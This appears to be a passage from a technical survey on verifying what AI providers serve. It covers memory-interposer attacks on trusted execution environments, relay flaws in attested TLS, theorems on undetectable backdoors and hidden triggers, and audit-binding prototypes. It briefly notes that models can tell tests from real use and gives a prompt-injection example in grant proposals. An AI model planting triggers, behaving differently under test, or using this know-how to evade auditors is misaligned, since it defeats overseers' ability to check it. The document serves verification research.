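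Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM on September 30, 2025. The attack used an interposer costing about $50 to secretly redirect the processor to different locations in DDR4, an older generation of memory. On Intel chips, it let an attacker read and write data inside SGX. On AMD chips, it bypassed the firmware defences that AMD had added after an earlier attack, according to The Hacker News (2025), and let an attacker compromise attestation and put a backdoor into a CVM. The researchers had told both companies in February.

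In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University only observed encrypted data, without altering it. Intel's response explains that because the encryption is deterministic, they could match ciphertext to likely contents and build up a dictionary. Intel says both attacks affect its third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, and acknowledges that either could expose SGX attestation keys. Losing such a key is worse than losing one customer's data, because the thief can sign reports for any software, and a client that checks the certificates will find nothing wrong.

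The WireTap team extended the attack to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, in TEE.fail, published in October 2025. Hobbyists could build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack works against Intel's TDX and SGX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and against AMD's SEV-SNP on Zen 5 chips. The researchers extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though its code was written to resist timing attacks and AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature was on. SecurityWeek reported that they also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation without attacking the GPU, because the attestation uses the CPU's CVM as its trust anchor. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

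*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer with parts costing $159. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and needed the memory to run slowly, which someone might have noticed. This one is smaller, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install, and the attacker does the rest through software. It drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly.

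On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used the device to give a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so the processor itself signed a false report. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode would prevent tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but not this forgery, because the attacker alters their own virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to dropped writes, though the researchers demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX.

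The chip makers' responses to these attacks have hardly changed. After Battering RAM, Intel, AMD and Arm all said that physical attacks were outside their products' threat model, the set of attackers a product is designed to resist. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. The TEE.fail researchers recommend software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive.

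### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks on TEEs don't require anyone to open the server. *Mior*, published in September 2026, needs only a malicious hypervisor. While the machine starts, the hypervisor diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. This leaves important protections on AMD's SEV-SNP uninitialised, even though the startup checks pass. The hypervisor can then read and change a CVM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, lets privileged software recover some of a CVM's data from traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

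These products are meant to withstand a hostile hypervisor, so the chip makers can't exclude such attacks from their threat models. AMD assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. If a firmware update fixes a vulnerability like these, clients can raise the minimum version they accept, and unpatched machines will fail the check. An interposer doesn't change the firmware version, so the report from a tampered server looks the same as before.

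### Relay attacks on attested TLS

A client can verify valid attestation evidence and still send its data to the wrong machine if the evidence isn't securely linked to the connection. That connection usually uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. In many products, the server also sends its attestation evidence during the handshake, which is called intra-handshake attestation.

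*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) tests whether this arrangement can tie evidence to a connection. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The test requires that if a client accepts evidence e on a connection with secret x, and the attested server issued e on a connection with secret y, then x = y. If x and y differ, an attacker may be sitting between the two connections.

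They tried seven values that a server might place in its signed report:

- a random number that the client sends as part of TLS
- a separate nonce that the client sends for attestation
- an "early exporter", which both sides compute from the client's opening message
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key
- the nonce, the public key and the early exporter together

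None of the seven prevented relay attacks. With a nonce alone, an attacker who intercepts the connection passes the nonce to a genuine machine, gets back a genuine report, and presents it to the client. The early exporter doesn't help, because the attacker can see everything it depends on. Adding the public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. An attacker who has that key can complete the handshake in the genuine machine's place.

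CVE-2026-33697, the official record of the flaw in Cocos AI, concerns this harder version. Lutra Security's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) explains that the attacker has to extract the temporary private key that the server uses for the handshake. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists the attack as highly complex and requiring local access. An attacker might get the key through a software bug or a physical attack, or because the machine generated it from poorly random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return such numbers while reporting success, though they don't claim that it broke any particular product.

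How serious key theft is depends partly on how long the key lasts. Meta's software makes a new key pair for every connection request, so a thief would have to get the key in time to use it on that connection. That would be hard for an outsider and easier for somebody who controls the host.

Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Their hardware examples score at most 5.9. The comparison seems to me an unreliable measure of danger, since it lists WireTap and TEE.fail without scores, presumably because the chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope.

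Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but attributes the flaw to one method of binding attestation evidence to a connection, not to the hardware. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the distinction is sound. A better protocol can remove this flaw without changing the chips.

The remedy is to finish the handshake first and attest afterwards, using a value that depends on the secrets of that connection. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe how Cocos AI did this in version 0.9.0, after versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 had been vulnerable. The server now puts

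H(K || E(nonce))

in its report, where E derives a value from the secrets of the TLS session. An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the genuine machine. The two sessions give different values of E, so the client rejects the relayed report even if the attacker has the private key.

Other projects responded at different speeds. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, archived its vulnerable prototype in July 2026, and the engineers behind a draft internet standard with the same weakness withdrew it the next day. In early September, Privasys, another developer of confidential computing software, switched two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists Privasys's server software as affected before version tdx-v0.2.43, or before tdx-gpu-v0.6.27 for the GPU build. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026)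 lists version 0.5.0 as the first unaffected release of Privasys's client library.

In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed two implementations as vulnerable: Meta's and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Meta had by then moved from using only the client's TLS random number to combining a nonce with the server's public key, but that combination is also among the seven that failed. Meta's October white paper still describes a report containing those two elements. Contrast 1.16.0, released since then, addresses a relay flaw. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) describes the flaw as a failure to tie reports to particular, physically trusted machines. Fixing that may not be the same as tying reports to the connection, which Sardar's group recommends.

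### When the operator is the suspect

The usual reply to these attacks is that they need physical access or an already compromised machine, which is a reasonable answer for many customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company may worry mainly about remote intruders and other tenants, and locked cages and cameras make it harder for a technician to fit an interposer unnoticed. But SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers thought rogue employees, law enforcement or someone in the supply chain could gain the necessary access. KU Leuven (2025) adds that the attack leaves no trace.

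The reply is much weaker when a user wants to check the operator's own promises. An AI company that runs its own data centre has the keys to the building, controls the hypervisor and can take a server apart whenever it likes. It meets every condition that the reply treats as an obstacle, and it can easily afford the $159. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point about their attack, since confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Gloria Z considers physical attacks in scope for any treaty on AI, where the inspected party would own the chips and might have a government's backing.

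Such an operator would need to tamper with only one machine. The Contrast advisory describes an attacker who can intercept network traffic and has extracted secrets from any single TEE machine under their control. An operator already controls its own network, and the compromised machine could sit in a laboratory, apart from the rest of the fleet. Binding evidence to the TLS session wouldn't stop this attack, because someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report containing whatever session value the client expects.

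A client could refuse reports from any chip that isn't on a list of known machines. The operator would then have to tamper with a listed server, which an independent inspector could examine and seal. But somebody has to compile the list, and participants in the internet standards process have asked how a client would obtain the legitimate chip identifiers. If the operator supplies the identifiers, it can include one from a machine it has tampered with in a laboratory.

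Having separate companies run the AI and own the servers would help more. An AI company that rents its servers can't fit an interposer without the owner's help, so a user would be deceived only if both companies took part or one deceived the other. The protection is weaker when the two have close commercial ties, and it doesn't stop attacks such as Mior if the AI company gains control of the hypervisor.

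Attestation makes cheating harder even for an operator that owns the whole system. Anthropic was able to introduce Fable 5's hidden safeguard by changing ordinary serving code. If clients had been checking a full measurement of that code, Anthropic would have had to forge evidence or break into its own hardware to hide the change, and more employees would probably have known that something was wrong.

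## Why knowing which code runs does not settle how it behaves

Even if the hardware is sound and a customer knows exactly which program and weights produce the answers, the customer still doesn't know whether the system steers its answers or contains a hidden trigger. Better hardware would not remove the main obstacles to finding out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker can correctly determine, for every program a provider might run, whether it ever leaks data. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The same limit applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

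No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will leak data. Suppose one existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then sends a file to a stranger. The new program leaks if and only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do that in every case.

The theorem applies only to a checker that must handle every program and never err. A checker can still be useful if it sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects some harmless programs. Programmers can also write a particular program in a form that makes proofs easier, and then prove what it does.

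Amazon's cloud business has used mathematical proof to verify a small component that controls all access to customers' data on its Graviton5 servers (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). Tests check particular cases, whereas the proof covers every sequence of events within its scope. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), put the models and proofs at about 330,000 lines, all checked by computer. The engineers designed the component for verification from the start. The proofs cover the core work of starting, running and closing virtual machines but not yet the management of attached devices, and they assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly. The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, extended their proofs to the binary code, which leaves fewer assumptions.

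Researchers disagree about how Rice's theorem applies to AI. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it to argue that no method can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, though developers could build provably aligned systems from proven parts. Earlier that year, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputed the results of a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, arguing that the theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide that a machine has a given trait.

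For today's language models, the number of possible inputs is probably the bigger problem. A fixed network that stops after a set number of tokens always finishes, so in principle someone could test every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>500</sup> possible 100-token prompts, which is too many to test. A proof also requires an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers can write "one virtual machine cannot read another's memory" as mathematics, and can do the same for some rules about data handling, but there is no agreed definition of an answer free from steering.

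### Why reading the weights reveals so little

A reviewer of serving code might find a line that sends customers on a certain list to a cheaper model, and could then trace what happens to those customers. A model's weights are billions of numbers that the serving code multiplies and adds to produce an answer, and they contain no such lines to find. Any one of those numbers may affect answers on many unrelated subjects. The code that does the arithmetic can be identical whether or not the model has been sabotaged.

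Developers have the same difficulty with their own models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the inner workings of models, concedes that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Researchers can find internal patterns that accompany particular concepts, and Anthropic's filters use probes that detect such patterns, but researchers cannot list everything a large model will do. The Future of Life Institute warns that a developer, or even the model itself, could therefore hide malicious behaviour in the weights. Access to the weights still helps auditors, mainly by allowing better experiments.

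### What random tests can show

If a system fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would fail on 100,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

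Even these figures hold only if the auditor tests a random sample of real requests and recognises every failure. Under zero data retention, there are no stored requests to sample. Steering is also hard to recognise, because a slightly biased answer can look ordinary on its own.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what happens when test prompts differ from real use. The evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. A trigger occurs in a fraction ε of test prompts and a fraction δ of real requests, and L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between triggered and ordinary requests. The evaluator runs m random tests on either a safe model or one with the trigger, and estimates its risk in real use. For at least one of the two models, the average error is at least

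(δL / 4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 in 100,000 test prompts but in half of real requests, and L is 1. The true risks of the two models differ by 0.5. After 3,000 tests, the average error is still at least 0.12, whatever estimation method the evaluator uses. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow but whose buyer drives only in a snowy region.

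Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't help the evaluator in the worst case. Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so each new question has the same chance ε of hitting one. In the example, an evaluator who asks 3,000 questions would find a trigger at most 3% of the time.

These results concern models built to be as hard to test as possible, whose ordinary answers show no sign of the trigger. They are not evidence that commercial models contain a trigger. Srivastava also shows that an evaluator could do much better with a probe that detects the hidden state from inside the model. If the probe caught 75% of triggered requests and wrongly flagged 25% of the others, then by Srivastava's formula about 39,500 real requests and as many test requests would be enough to estimate the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But the evaluator has to know the probe's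 accuracy, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger.

### Triggers that somebody plants

An accidental fault appears as often as the inputs that cause it. Someone who plants a fault can choose a trigger that testers will never send, and then use it at will. An auditor therefore cannot judge how much harm the fault could do from how often it appears in ordinary traffic. If the trigger is a random password of 12 letters and digits, there are about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 100,000 years. A trigger could also be a date or a customer's name. It could even be the absence of any sign of a test, since AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can already tell tests from real use.

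Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, no efficient method can find traces of a planted trigger in a model's weights. They studied classifiers, and gave the example of a bank that buys a model for judging loan applications. The seller keeps a secret key and can use it to make tiny changes to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

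The most general theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a seller can add a backdoor to any model, and that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot detect it. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The seller adds a signature checker to the model, and if one part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker sets the output. To find such an input without the key, an auditor would have to forge a signature. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, because these are enough to build secure signatures. Someone who read the weights might notice the checker, since it is not hidden, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

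Another theorem covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) calls undetectability by such auditors a strictly stronger guarantee than undetectability by outsiders, since these auditors can also run every test an outsider can. The theorem applies to a type of network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. The seller draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, and detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on the same problems. If they are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one.

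The seller otherwise follows the agreed training procedure exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the bank could therefore demand proof that the right algorithm ran on the right data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers. The same presumably applies to hardware attestation of a training run.

### How far the backdoor theorems reach

The network in the stronger theorem is far simpler than a language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof requires a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report another weakness. In the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently produce misleading inputs even more effective than the key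 holder's.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deep networks that avoids this weakness. The trainer hides a secret vector z in a random first layer that compresses n input numbers into m. Adding z to any input gives a very different input with almost the same output, which could cause a recognition system to make a false match. Finding any such pair without z is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The statistical distance between backdoored and honestly trained networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When m is much smaller than n, even an auditor with every weight and unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

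This construction also works only if the first layer stays random and frozen, the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers roughly preserve distances. Developers don't normally build language models this way. Other researchers have used obfuscation, a cryptographic method of making code unintelligible without changing what it does, to extend undetectable backdoors to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those versions far from practical.

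Some later work favours the auditor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from those examples, an auditor can use the same training procedure to learn to recognise it too. The auditor needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

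That is somewhat reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data, which Anthropic says it can't fully rule out, but much less so about a dishonest provider, who can alter the weights or the random numbers directly. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger also has no labelled examples to start from.

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. The program receives random inputs, most of which it handles correctly, and a majority vote over repeated attempts makes an error very unlikely. This works because addition has a known structure. The paper's methods for AI models similarly require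 the correct answers to follow a roughly linear, polynomial or other simple mathematical pattern, and open-ended conversation has no known pattern of that kind.

### What lies outside the measurement

Attestation covers only what the hardware, or software it has measured, has checked, so a customer rarely knows everything that shapes an answer. If the measured code downloads a settings file and applies any steering vector it finds there, the measurement is the same whether the file is empty or contains a vector that favours one company. Someone who reads the source can see that the code accepts vectors, but not which one it is using today. Claude Fable's original safeguard could have reached an attested server through such a file. Search results and retrieved documents also arrive after the measurement, and they can change an answer as much as a prompt can.

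In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system with this kind of boundary. A guardrail is a filter that checks what an AI agent receives, does or writes. They placed an open-source guardrail in a TEE, then loaded the developer's private agent, keeping its design secret. Users could verify that the guardrail had run when the agent produced an answer. In simulated attacks, they altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer, and verification detected every change. The TEE made generating and checking answers 25% to 38% slower.

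The measurement did not cover the agent. If the guardrail software had a flaw that let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the checks. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find ways to get harmful answers past it. The language model that judged whether content was safe ran on an outside service, which users had to decide whether to trust. That model caught only 54% of unsafe content in the tests. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

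The systems that carry data to and from the TEE also matter, because proof that the TEE kept nothing doesn't cover them. A gateway that can't read an encrypted request may still be able to record who sent it or direct it to a particular approved server. The application that receives the TEE's answer may store it.

Providers can bring more of the service inside the boundary. Meta's software already checks models and prompts against a public log before loading them, and it could check a settings file the same way. But each addition gives auditors more to examine and enlarges the trusted computing base. Nobody can approve the hash of a live web page in advance, so auditors can only examine how the measured code handles such content.

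### Which check can detect what

The table lists what each method can detect in principle, assuming that the hardware is sound, the public log is complete and has witnesses, customers' software refuses unlogged versions, and an inspector can read both the serving code and the weights.

| Claim | Hash | Attestation | Source inspection | Behavioural audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code for everyone | An extra version in the log, but not who receives it | A server running unapproved code | Rules within the shared code that treat some users differently | Clear differences between test accounts, but not special treatment of an untested user |
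| Stated model version | A changed file, if the inspector can obtain it | Substituted weights, if the measured code checks their hash | Rules that can send a request to another model | A clearly different model, but perhaps not a slightly altered one |
| Nothing retained | Nothing about storage | Unapproved logging code inside the TEE, but not copies made elsewhere | Code that stores or forwards requests, in the parts inspected | Very little, unless stored data resurfaces |
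| No hidden steering | A later change to a prompt, filter or steering file that has its own hash | Unapproved steering components inside the measured boundary | Steering in the prompts and serving code, but not reliably in the weights | Bias that is common and strong enough to show up in the tests |
| No hidden trigger | A later change to the weights, but not a trigger already present | Substituted weights or code, but not a trigger in the approved version | A trigger in the serving code, but not reliably one in the weights | Common triggers, but not rare or cryptographically protected ones |

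## Prototypes that tie an audit result to the model being served

An audit result applies only to the weights the auditor tested, and the provider can serve different weights afterward. Customers normally can't tell whether the audited weights produced their answers. Researchers have built prototypes that let customers check this with hashes and attestation. Others use cryptographic proofs or rerun past requests, which can reduce the reliance on trusted chips.

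### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for parties that don't trust one another. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions because a provider that had seen them could train its model to pass. Both upload their material to a TEE whose software anyone can rebuild and inspect.

1. The auditor agrees the audit code and test data with a regulator.
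2. A TEE starts from the public software image, creates a pair of keys and attests to the public one. The provider and the auditor check this attestation and use the key to encrypt their uploads.
3. The provider uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the audit code and data.
4. The TEE runs the audit in a sandbox, a closed compartment that stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements. Only a single overall result, R, comes out.
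5. The TEE signs an attestation that binds the hash of the model and the hash of the audit material to R, publishes it in a transparency log and shuts down.
6. To serve users, a new TEE fetches that attestation from the log and includes it in its own. The provider uploads the model again, and the TEE shuts down if its hash differs from the audited one.
7. The user checks the new TEE's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed record of

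(H(M), p, x, R),

where M is the model, p the prompt and x the answer.

The user can then check that the answer came from the model that got result R. If the answer is harmful, the user can show the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

In the paper's main text, the TEE signs R along with the two hashes in step 5, but in the appendix's pseudocode it signs only the hashes, and R is published separately. An operator who followed the pseudocode could publish a false score next to a genuine attestation.

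The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with four processor cores and no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, after rounding its weights to 4 bits to fit into memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks (standard test sets): MMLU for general knowledge, XSum for summaries and ToxicChat for abusive requests.

The TEE produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a GPU. An audit that needed 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes, and would cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The abstract gives a ratio of 21.7, but according to the paper's price table, that is for ordinary processors without a TEE. Most of the added cost comes from running without a GPU, since the TEE itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead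 to fall to perhaps five times on GPUs that support confidential computing.

Rounding the weights creates another difficulty, because the provider may want to serve the full model. The protocol lets a TEE round the weights and sign the hashes of both versions, so that users can accept the rounded model's audit as an approximation of the full model's. In the tests, the rounded model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. Some of that difference came from other settings, but the approximation may still be loose.

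The result also depends on trusting Amazon, which both supplies the TEE and runs the cloud. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, and each could choose which attestation to trust. That would make a result harder to fake, but breaking any one of the TEEs could then leak the weights or the test questions. The audit code also supplied its own system prompt, so the hashes would have to include the system prompt used by the served model.

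### Evidence about a single answer

A provider has to repeat such an audit whenever it changes the model. Proof-of-Guardrail, which attests to the filter around a private agent, as described earlier, avoids this because the attested part stays the same when the agent changes. For each message and response, the TEE signs the filter program's measurement together with a hash of both texts. Jin and colleagues ran it as a chatbot on Telegram, where users could ask for the proof during the conversation. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic server that could run the agent without a TEE, mainly because everything inside the TEE has to fit in memory.

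Jin and colleagues warn that this is not proof of safety. In their example, a financial news agent gets past the filter and then presents a valid proof alongside false advice. Even without an attack, the filters made many mistakes. When the content filter flagged something as unsafe, it was right 59% of the time. A fact-checking filter caught 81% of false statements but recognised only 61% of true ones. To stop an agent from breaking the filter from inside the TEE, Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load the private part only as text prompts, with no executable code.

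Bicakci designed something similar for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency can't publish its scoring rules because applicants would tailor their proposals to the model. But rejected applicants may want evidence that the agency used the approved model and rules on the proposal they submitted.

The design gives each proposal an "attested evaluation bundle" containing hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text and everything the model received. The bundle also includes the model's output, a measurement of the model and scoring rules, and an independent timestamp. The agency publishes the hashes of its approved configuration when it adopts the policy, so an appeals board can later compare them with the bundle.

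The agency cleans each proposal because an applicant might hide instructions to the model in it, for example in white text that asks for the maximum score. Software removes hidden text and records anything suspicious. This software runs outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to confirm that the agency hadn't removed anything else.

Bicakci's paper contains no prototype or measurements, and its claim is narrow, since a biased model that applies poor scoring rules would pass every check. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved hashes itself, so Bicakci prefers an independent custodian.

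### AFTUNE's spot checks

A TEE has to be large enough for whatever runs inside it. AFTUNE, the system presented in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reduces this problem by running the model on ordinary GPUs and later using a TEE to check small pieces of the work. It covers inference (running the model to get answers) and fine-tuning, in which the provider trains a model further on a customer's data.

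A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. AFTUNE divides this computation into blocks of a few layers and, for fine-tuning, a few training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer, who later picks some blocks at random. A TEE loads each chosen block, checks the saved numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results with the saved ones.

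The provider has to choose which blocks to tamper with before it knows which ones the customer will check. If it tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. A matching hash alone proves little, because the provider computes the hashes itself. But each block's input is the previous block's output, and the chain starts from data the customer supplied and a base model whose hash the provider had already published.

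The overhead of recording is low enough for practical use. In one typical setting, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples took 76 seconds with recording and 63 without, and the records took up 146 gigabytes. Checking one block took 48 seconds. During inference with that model and Qwen3-14B, recording slowed responses by 4% to 15% and stored less than four megabytes per request. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds.

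Spot checks work much better against large-scale cheating than against small edits. By the paper's calculations, a customer who checks 5% of blocks has a 99% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider alters a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half the blocks catches it only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the block size.

The inference checks are further limited because the TEE's processor and the GPU round numbers differently, so the comparison has to allow for small mismatches. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the mismatches from rounding alone were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to make to alter an answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for inference that customers want to verify. That format takes twice the memory of bfloat16, and commercial services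 generally use 16 bits or fewer. The low overheads above were apparently measured with bfloat16, so they would presumably be higher in a secure version.

AFTUNE also inherits the weaknesses of its TEE. Its checks run on the provider's machines, using Intel's SGX and TDX, so a provider that tampered with those machines could forge a passing result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model matching the provider's cryptographic commitment produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. Customers can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and they need to trust the cryptography but not a chip maker. ZKAudit, a 2024 system, applied this to audits. The provider published commitments to its training data and weights, proved that training on the data had produced the weights, and could then prove that its answers to an auditor's questions were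 correct. ZKAudit handled image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are far smaller than today's language models.

To make such a proof, the provider rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. Most of a language model's work is computing long sums of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a method for proving a sum of 2<sup>n</sup> terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple polynomial. If the prover lied, the polynomial would almost certainly fail a later check.

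Checking the proof is quick, but producing it is slow because it has to account for every intermediate number. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. This fitted on one GPU only because the software handled one layer at a time.

Published proving costs vary enormously:

- zkLLM, from 2024, needs about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token input. One pass produces one new token.
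- zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens from a model that needed less than a tenth of a second to produce them, according to *zkComposer* (2026). That is a slowdown of roughly 1,560 times.
- FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, puts the proof at about 18.8 megabytes per request. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an eight-GPU server needs to read the prompt.
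- The company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single GPU.

Attestable's reported speed is far higher than the other systems', but Xia and colleagues caution that the systems they compare use different hardware, security levels and input lengths. If the speed holds under comparable conditions, a provider could prove answers much faster than people read them.

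A proof can also cover an audit directly. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system in which the auditor chooses the inputs and the provider proves how well a committed model scores on them. The provider must first commit to the weights, which took about two minutes per billion parameters. Proving a 512-token test then took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

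Most of these proofs concern a slightly different model from the one in use. Song points out that they cover a version converted to whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. The two versions' outputs can diverge over a long answer, and then an honest provider can't prove what it served.

FlashProve-Next leaves the service unchanged. The provider commits to the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules, records each computation, and later proves that a random selection of small pieces is correct to within a rounding error. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples miss it with probability (1 − σ)<sup>k</sup>. The default settings assume σ is one half and use 105 samples for each of three kinds of check. They use this many because a cheating provider could generate proofs in private until a random selection missed the fault. With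 105 samples, a provider that made 2<sup>64</sup> attempts would still have at most a 2<sup>−41</sup> chance of succeeding.

However, at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Lowering both thresholds to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song's guarantee also excludes small changes to the output, so a provider that did all the promised computation and then altered a few words to favour a product might not be caught. Song's main demonstration took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

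*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up some secrecy for speed. The provider commits to the whole computation, then reveals only the numbers along selected paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, which a provider of a closed model would probably not want to reveal request after request.

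### Rerunning past requests

The simplest way to check an answer is to rerun the request and see whether the answer is the same. This requires the weights, so for a closed model the checker must be the provider, an auditor with access to them, or software in a sealed environment.

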